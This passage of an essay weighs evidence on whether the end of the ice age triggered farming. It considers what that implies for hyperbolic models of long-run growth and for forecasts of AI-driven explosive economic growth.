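The test provides little evidence about a trigger because the melting ice that separated the regions was part of the same change of climate. All five regions entered the Holocene together, so its arrival can't explain why the Old World was ahead of Australia in 1500. A larger population can, and so can better land or more useful wild species. Jared Diamond's *Discover* article "Ten Thousand Years of Solitude", Kremer's source for the Tasmanian case, describes a society cut off for 10,000 years. Kremer adds that the Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, which suggests that a very small population can lose technology. This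 evidence concerns how fast people progressed after the ice age, and it would be just as relevant if climate had determined when farming began.

Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, compares regions before farming began and gets a result that goes against Kremer. Larger populations accumulate more genetic variation, and Africans are the most genetically diverse people today. Birchenall infers that sub-Saharan Africa had the largest or oldest population in the world before farming, yet its people were among the last to farm independently. If population size alone determined when farming began, Africans should have started early. But older populations also accumulate more variation, and Birchenall accepts that current methods can't separate the effects of age and size.

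### Trigger or enabling condition

A trigger is an exogenous change that starts a transition that would not otherwise have happened at that time. An enabling condition is necessary for the transition but not enough to cause it alone. The conclusion of the four-step argument follows only if the end of the ice age was a trigger, but most of the argument's evidence would fit an enabling condition equally well.

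The delays help to distinguish a trigger from an enabling condition. If the Holocene had been enough to set off farming, people should have started soon after it began, wherever suitable plants grew. South-west Asians started within a few centuries, but eastern North Americans took between 5,700 and 7,200 years, depending on which evidence one accepts. Nobody farmed in the previous warm period. Climate may have been a trigger in south-west Asia, but for the world as a whole it looks much more like an enabling condition. This is also the natural reading of Richerson and colleagues, who attribute the timing of farming in each region to the competitive ratchet.

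Dow and Reed reverse the roles. In their model, foragers live on some of the foods around them and become very good at getting them. Children copy their elders' techniques with small errors and keep the errors that work better. But every food has a best possible technique, so progress eventually stops, and nobody learns about unused foods. A better climate can end this stagnation by raising the population until neglected foods are worth the trouble, and a worse climate can end it by making the usual foods scarce. People keep what they have learned, so they are more skilled at each shock than they were at the last.

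In this account, climate triggers every burst of innovation, but only once enough knowledge has accumulated. That would explain why earlier warm spells did not lead to farming, but it also means the end of the ice age would have led to little innovation without tens of thousands of years of earlier learning. Climate would have determined when farming began, but leaving accumulated ideas out of the fourth step would still be a mistake.

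There is some genetic evidence that differences between groups of foragers helped determine which groups took up farming. Leonardi, Barbujani and Manica (2017), in *An earlier revolution*, reconstructed the past sizes of 64 present-day populations from Africa, Siberia, and south-east Asia and Oceania, and checked the result with a second method on 24 of them. About 20,000 years ago, long before farming, the ancestors of today's food producers already had larger effective populations than the ancestors of today's foragers. More productive surroundings did not explain this gap in Africa and south-east Asia, although they explained much of its later growth in Siberia. Leonardi and colleagues suggest that the future farmers may have been more settled, better connected or simply more numerous. If they are right, some groups were better prepared than others to use a change of climate that reached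 them all.

Christiano, who defends continuous acceleration, concedes in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that farming is the best candidate for a real discontinuity. He divides food into what people find, which fluctuates without much of a trend, and what they grow, which can keep rising. Total growth therefore speeds up when grown food becomes a large part of the total.

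An invented example shows how sharp the speed-up could be. Suppose people find 100 units of food a year and grow one, and the amount they grow increases by 0.1% a year. At first the total grows by only 0.001% a year. After about 4,600 years people grow half their food, and the total grows by 0.05% a year. After another 2,300 years it grows by 0.09%. Total growth has become about ninety times faster, although cultivation has grown at the same rate throughout and the climate hasn't changed. Christiano adds that the real transition was probably more blurred, because better technology also helps people to find food. Even so, a sudden speed-up around the start of farming would not, by itself, be evidence of an outside trigger or of hyperbolic growth.

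### Population growth before and after farming

Christiano also accepts that the case for continuous acceleration would be weaker if growth before farming was zero rather than slow. He thinks it was slow, but Dow and Reed think it was typically centred on zero. They point out that the usual estimates of world population multiply the area people inhabited by the density of modern foragers, so the estimates rise whenever people settle a new continent, even if nobody has invented anything. In studies of single regions, they find long periods of static population, or swings that follow the climate. The main exception is coastal Peru, where slow exponential growth remains possible, although rising seas may have destroyed the early sites.

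Most of these regional studies use radiocarbon dates. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material. Archaeologists therefore add up the dates from a region, each spread over its margin of error, and treat the total as a measure of relative population. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly did this with 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population there grew by 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same rate. Zahid and colleagues conclude that global climate or human biology, rather than farming, governed long-run growth.

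If that is correct, farming did not produce a lasting step in the growth rate. The rate would have stayed constant for thousands of years while population multiplied, as one expects when B is 0. Climate could still have caused faster growth, since foragers and farmers both lived in the Holocene. But the series from Wyoming and Colorado begins only 13,000 years ago, so it can't show whether growth sped up when the ice age ended. The population there also levelled off and then fell between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago. North America as a whole shows no such decline, so some of the people may have moved away.

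Other European evidence suggests that farming did matter. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compares radiocarbon dates with the share of young skeletons in cemeteries, which rises when women have more children. The two measures correlate, and both show faster growth after farming arrived. Because farming reached Europe thousands of years after the Holocene began, this counts against the idea that the better climate alone raised growth. Zahid and colleagues reply that cemeteries give evidence of birth rates but not death rates, and that a tiny difference between the two can change the result. On their assumptions, an increase from 4.11 to 4.15 births per woman would double the growth rate from 0.04% to 0.08%.

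The two findings may be compatible, because a series of local booms and busts could leave the long-run average almost unchanged. Shennan, Downey and colleagues (2013), in *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe*, found that regional populations surged when farming arrived and later crashed. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C predicts levels of genetic admixture among European early farmers* describes a similar pattern across Europe and the Near East, where growth was steady and exponential, with no lasting break from the trend before farming, apart from a possible rise during the 500 years in which farming spread through most of Europe. Roodman read the regional evidence the opposite way. The radiocarbon research was his favourite part of Garfinkel's essay because it suggested to him that farming had brought distinct accelerations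 in different regions.

There are good reasons to doubt that this method measures growth precisely. Old material decays, so researchers correct for the loss. In the study of Europe and the Near East, this correction lowers estimated growth from 0.044% to 0.034% a year. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* warns that published rates may not be fully comparable because researchers calculate them in different ways. Christiano's objection is more serious for the question of farming. When people settle down, build houses and make different things, they leave different amounts of datable material, so a change in how they live can look like a change in their numbers. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are almost useless for telling a smooth trend from a step.

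Geneticists estimate past population growth from genetic variation among living people. Hawks (2011), in *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions in Africa*, discusses a study by Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain, who found that populations in Europe, Africa and south-east Asia grew about five times as fast after farming began as during earlier expansions of foragers. Taken at face value, this is the best genetic evidence that farming raised growth, and it contradicts Zahid and colleagues. The result would fit either a step change or a hyperbolic trend in which the earlier expansions were part of the build-up. Hawks sees two phases of growth in Africa, one before 30,000 years ago and one with farming.

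Other genetic studies place the start of growth before farming. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2011) reached that conclusion in *Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time*, using DNA that people inherit only from their mothers. *Autosomal Resequence Data Reveal Late Stone Age Signals of Population Expansion in Sub-Saharan African Foraging and Farming Populations* finds growth among the ancestors of both foragers and farmers that began less than 50,000 years ago but before the Holocene. If populations were already growing during the ice age, the change in climate did not start that growth, and Dow and Reed's average growth rate of zero is too low for at least some regions.

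But geneticists measure effective population size, which depends on mating patterns, migration and the division of people into separate groups as well as the number of people. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay gives the example of a farming tribe that wipes out and replaces a distant one. The total population might then grow quickly while the effective size collapses, because so much genetic variety has been lost. The reconstructions by Leonardi and colleagues may show this pattern. In many of their populations, the effective size falls between 10,000 and 4,000 years ago, while archaeologists find that farming was increasing the number of people.

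## What a trigger would change in the growth estimates and in AI forecasts

If the end of the ice age set off farming, the evidence that the scale exponent B is above 0 should not depend on the speed-up that followed. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel describes a similar test. He fits the hyperbolic equation to the *Atlas* population figures, beginning in 10,000 BCE and adding later dates one at a time. When he weights every interval equally, B is not significantly above 0 until the data reach about 1750, though it is significantly below Kremer's value of 1. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.5.

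Some intervals last a century and others last millennia, so Garfinkel also weighted each one by its length. B is then significantly above 0 for most of the period, but this result comes mostly from one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that interval, B again isn't significantly above 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

### The slow first interval

Roodman's population figures, which follow the *Atlas* up to 1400, show why it matters so much. The growth rates here are calculated from his totals.

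| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.0045% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 5 to 168 | 0.070% |
| 1–1700 CE | 168 to 603 | 0.075% |
| 1700–1820 CE | 603 to 1,042 | 0.46% |
| 1820–1950 CE | 1,042 to 2,528 | 0.68% |

The population's average growth rate was about sixteen times higher after 5000 BCE than before. The rate then hardly changed until 1700, although the population itself grew 120-fold. If B were 0.55, the population should have grown more than three times as fast between 1 and 1700 CE as in the previous five thousand years, but on these figures it grew only 7% faster.

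The first interval has the smallest population and by far the slowest growth, so it changes the slope of any regression line through the points. Weighting the intervals by length makes the effect much stronger. Roodman's series has 23 intervals before 1700, and this one covers 5,000 of the 11,700 years, so it gets 43% of the total weight. Its growth rate also depends on a guess about the population in 10,000 BCE. If 2 million people were alive then instead of 4 million, growth over the interval was about four times as fast.

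Someone who thinks a change in climate triggered farming has a reason to leave this interval out, because the contrast with later growth would reflect the arrival of farming. But nearly all of the interval falls in the Holocene, so the trigger could explain the contrast only if growth sped up several thousand years after the climate changed. The slow shift from growing a few crops to depending on them could explain that delay, but it would then matter at least as much as the climate in explaining when growth sped up.

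### Telling a step from a feedback loop

Adding modern data makes B clearly positive, but a lasting step change in the growth rate would also make it positive. Suppose an economy grows at 0.05% a year until 1700 and at 2% a year after that, and that it is typically 100 times larger in the second period. Growth is 40 times faster at 100 times the size. Since 100^0.80 is about 40, the fitted B is 0.80, even though size has no effect on growth in either period. This is why Garfinkel concentrates on the centuries before industry. Kremer's theory predicts that growth was already speeding up then, which a step change at the Industrial Revolution does not require.

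Roodman replied that much of Garfinkel's essay tests whether B is 1, although any value above 0 gives hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel accepted this. The point applies to his own result, whose confidence interval reaches 0.5, just short of Roodman's estimate of 0.55. The early data are too weak to show whether B is 0 or above 0.

Roodman also replies that comparing curves means little without an explicit model of the errors. If the errors can take any form, every curve fits, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. A proper model specifies how the errors should behave, for instance that one high error should not make the next more likely to be high. Garfinkel used ordinary regression errors and concedes that Roodman's method might give a different answer.

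Christiano argues from arithmetic that growth must have sped up at some point after farming began. Output rose about fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE. At the same rate, it would have risen about 13,000-fold (5^(10,000/1,700)) over the previous ten thousand years. Roodman's series shows a 49-fold rise, and the early figures are surely not wrong by a factor of several hundred. But Christiano admits that the calculation is very sensitive to the figure for 1 CE. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the implied earlier rise falls to about 100-fold, which is much more believable.

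The calculation also doesn't show when growth sped up. Extended back only to 5000 BCE, the population growth rate of 1 to 1700 CE implies a 43-fold rise by 1 CE, compared with 34-fold in the series. The gap is larger for output, 118-fold compared with 39-fold, because Maddison's estimates of income per head rise by about 40% between 1 and 1700. Even so, most of the acceleration Christiano finds comes from the same early interval as Garfinkel's weighted result.

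The slow first interval disappears in another dataset, HYDE, a Dutch database of past land use and population. Yakovenko (2025) uses its estimates in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* and finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, then gradual acceleration, then a switch to a much faster hyperbolic path in about 1693. The number of people added each year roughly quadrupled around the switch. This would be a mixture of feedback and a step, with the step at industrialisation instead of farming. But Roodman chose not to use an earlier version of the HYDE population figures because they seemed mainly to fill in the gaps between older estimates. A smooth early curve may reflect the method used to fill those gaps.

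### Where the model goes wrong

Roodman also checked his model against history by fitting it only to the data before a given date and calculating how likely the next figure was. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier data. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while the four figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles. Runs of errors like these violate the model's assumptions. In the preferred fit, the probability of getting such strongly correlated errors by chance is 0.7%. Roodman accepts that growth may be better described as a series of episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past.

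The recent errors also affect the forecast. When Roodman ends his preferred series in 2000, the median year of explosion is 2031. When he extends the series to 2019, the median is 2047, sixteen years later.

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, noticed that the model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, even though the model was fitted to data through 2019. World output had recently grown by about 3.5% a year, and the richest economies by about 2%. The starting rate matters a lot because the model's growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold, and the early doublings take longest. The unadjusted model gives a 50% chance that growth reaches 30% a year by 2043. When Davidson forced it to start from 3.5%, the date moved to about 2075, and starting from 2% moved it to 2110 or later. He doesn't claim that the adjusted versions are better, since recent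 growth may have been unusually slow, but they show how much the 2043 date depends on starting from a growth rate well above the actual one.

Von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population on 13 November 2026 has failed. The date has passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. He chose the day because it was his birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the original paper gave a margin of about five and a half years either way. The historian Alan MacEachern says the equation gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993. It failed because people chose to have fewer children. When Roodman fits his own model to population instead of output, the median explosion year is 2175. A hyperbolic curve can fit two thousand years of data and still fail within decades if the behavior behind that data changes.

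### Forecasts without a smooth trend

Forecasters can reject the hyperbolic trend without predicting steady growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the past two million years as three periods of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial economy is approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years. This version has a sharp switch to farming and a gradual one to industry. Its average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, but it also has more adjustable parameters.

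If the next change in speed were as large as one of the earlier ones, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. The date is much less certain. If the industrial period lasts for as many doublings as an earlier one did, Hanson's preferred version puts its end in 1976 or 1996. A simpler version gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, the last by analogy with the evolution of animal brains.

A climate trigger would make these dates less reliable, and would affect the estimate of speed less. Hanson suggests that a new way of growing may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size. If the climate determined when farming began, we can learn little from the length of the hunting period about how large an economy has to become before the next change, which leaves very few earlier periods to learn from. How much faster farming economies grew than hunting economies is still informative,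 because it depends mostly on what farming can do.

Garfinkel bases his own forecast on the two past jumps in the growth rate. He thinks at least one more is more likely than not, though less likely than on the hyperbolic view, and he sets no deadline. If climate caused the first jump, industrialisation is the only remaining example of an economy speeding up its own growth, and he doubts that size explains that one either. China had about 30 times Britain's population and was about as advanced, yet it is usually thought to have made negligible technological progress while Britain industrialised. Christiano thinks Europe was already well ahead by 1700, but another commenter cites historians who disagree.

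Christiano draws a weaker conclusion from the record: "maybe, maybe not". He expects the time until the next acceleration to be a small multiple of the current doubling time, so he counts doublings of output instead of years. By Roodman's figures, output has doubled about fifteen and a half times since 10,000 BCE, and seven and a half of those doublings came after 1700. The origins of farming therefore have little effect on his forecast. He thinks even "maybe" is an important change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past.

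Holden Karnofsky, another colleague of Roodman's, writes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that if better data ruled out a smooth acceleration, he would drop Roodman's extrapolation and use something like Hanson's, which also allows for a dramatic speed-up this century. His theoretical reasons for expecting AI to cause explosive growth would stay the same, but he would lose some historical support for them. That seems right, although Hanson's extrapolation relies on a pattern of two or three transitions, one of which may have had an outside cause.

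### How AI could restore the feedback

Davidson's main objection to Roodman's extrapolation is that the feedback from output to population has stopped working. Since about 1880, people have had fewer children as they have become richer. Davidson prefers models in which each 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last, so steady growth requires an ever larger number of researchers. If world population levels off, these models predict that growth will gradually slow.

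AI could change this by doing the work of researchers. An economy could then spend its output on more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. Davidson concludes that Roodman's model is a poor guide to when this will happen. The model describes growth while the feedback is working, but it can't predict when AI will make it work again.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a condition for the new feedback to speed up. The condition depends on r, the number of times the supply of AI research labour doubles when R, the total research done so far, doubles. In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so the labour supply is proportional to R^r. Each year's work adds to R in proportion to that labour, so R grows at a percentage rate proportional to R^(r−1). This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to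 r − 1, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Forecasters can estimate r from the recent history of software, without any figures for ancient populations.

A feedback loop alone is therefore not enough for explosive growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. The main argument against explosive growth is that some essential part of the process will lag behind. If people still have to do a tenth of the work in a research project, and AI does the rest instantly, the project goes at most ten times as fast. After that one-off gain, progress depends on people again. The economic historian Anton Howes describes a similar effect in a comment on Garfinkel's essay. Farming and manufacturing have recently made very large gains in productivity, but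 they are now such a small share of GDP that the gains hardly show in total growth.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models human labour, computing power and data as possible bottlenecks. Higher output can pay for more computers and data collection, so a loop that stalls in software might continue through the wider economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar loop in physical production. Until now, adding machines without adding workers has eventually done little to raise output. If AI and robots replaced the workers, machines could build more machines at an accelerating rate until natural resources became scarce.

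Explosive growth doesn't require acceleration of this kind. An economy that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year, well above the 30% threshold, even if its growth rate never rises again. Christiano imagines an automated sector that doubles every year or two inside a slower economy. Once the sector makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. He made the same argument about farmed food.

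### Whether AI would be a trigger

AI's origin is endogenous, because companies pay for it out of the output of a growing economy and build it on earlier inventions. It would therefore not be a trigger in the sense that a change of climate was. Roodman likewise suggests that an AI revolution could be one more stage in a development that began with toolmaking apes.

But a change that the economy itself produces can still break the trend. If Davidson is right, AI would restore a link between output and ideas that weakened more than a century ago, and growth could jump to a rate that no fit to earlier data would have predicted. It is also possible that a change of climate started farming and that feedback between people and ideas governed growth from then on. So even if the end of the ice age triggered farming, this would not mean that the next speed-up needs an outside event.

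Foragers could not have foreseen the end of the ice age by studying their own economy, but people today can watch AI develop and measure how much research it does. Christiano says he mostly looks at what is happening in technology because the historical record leaves the question open.
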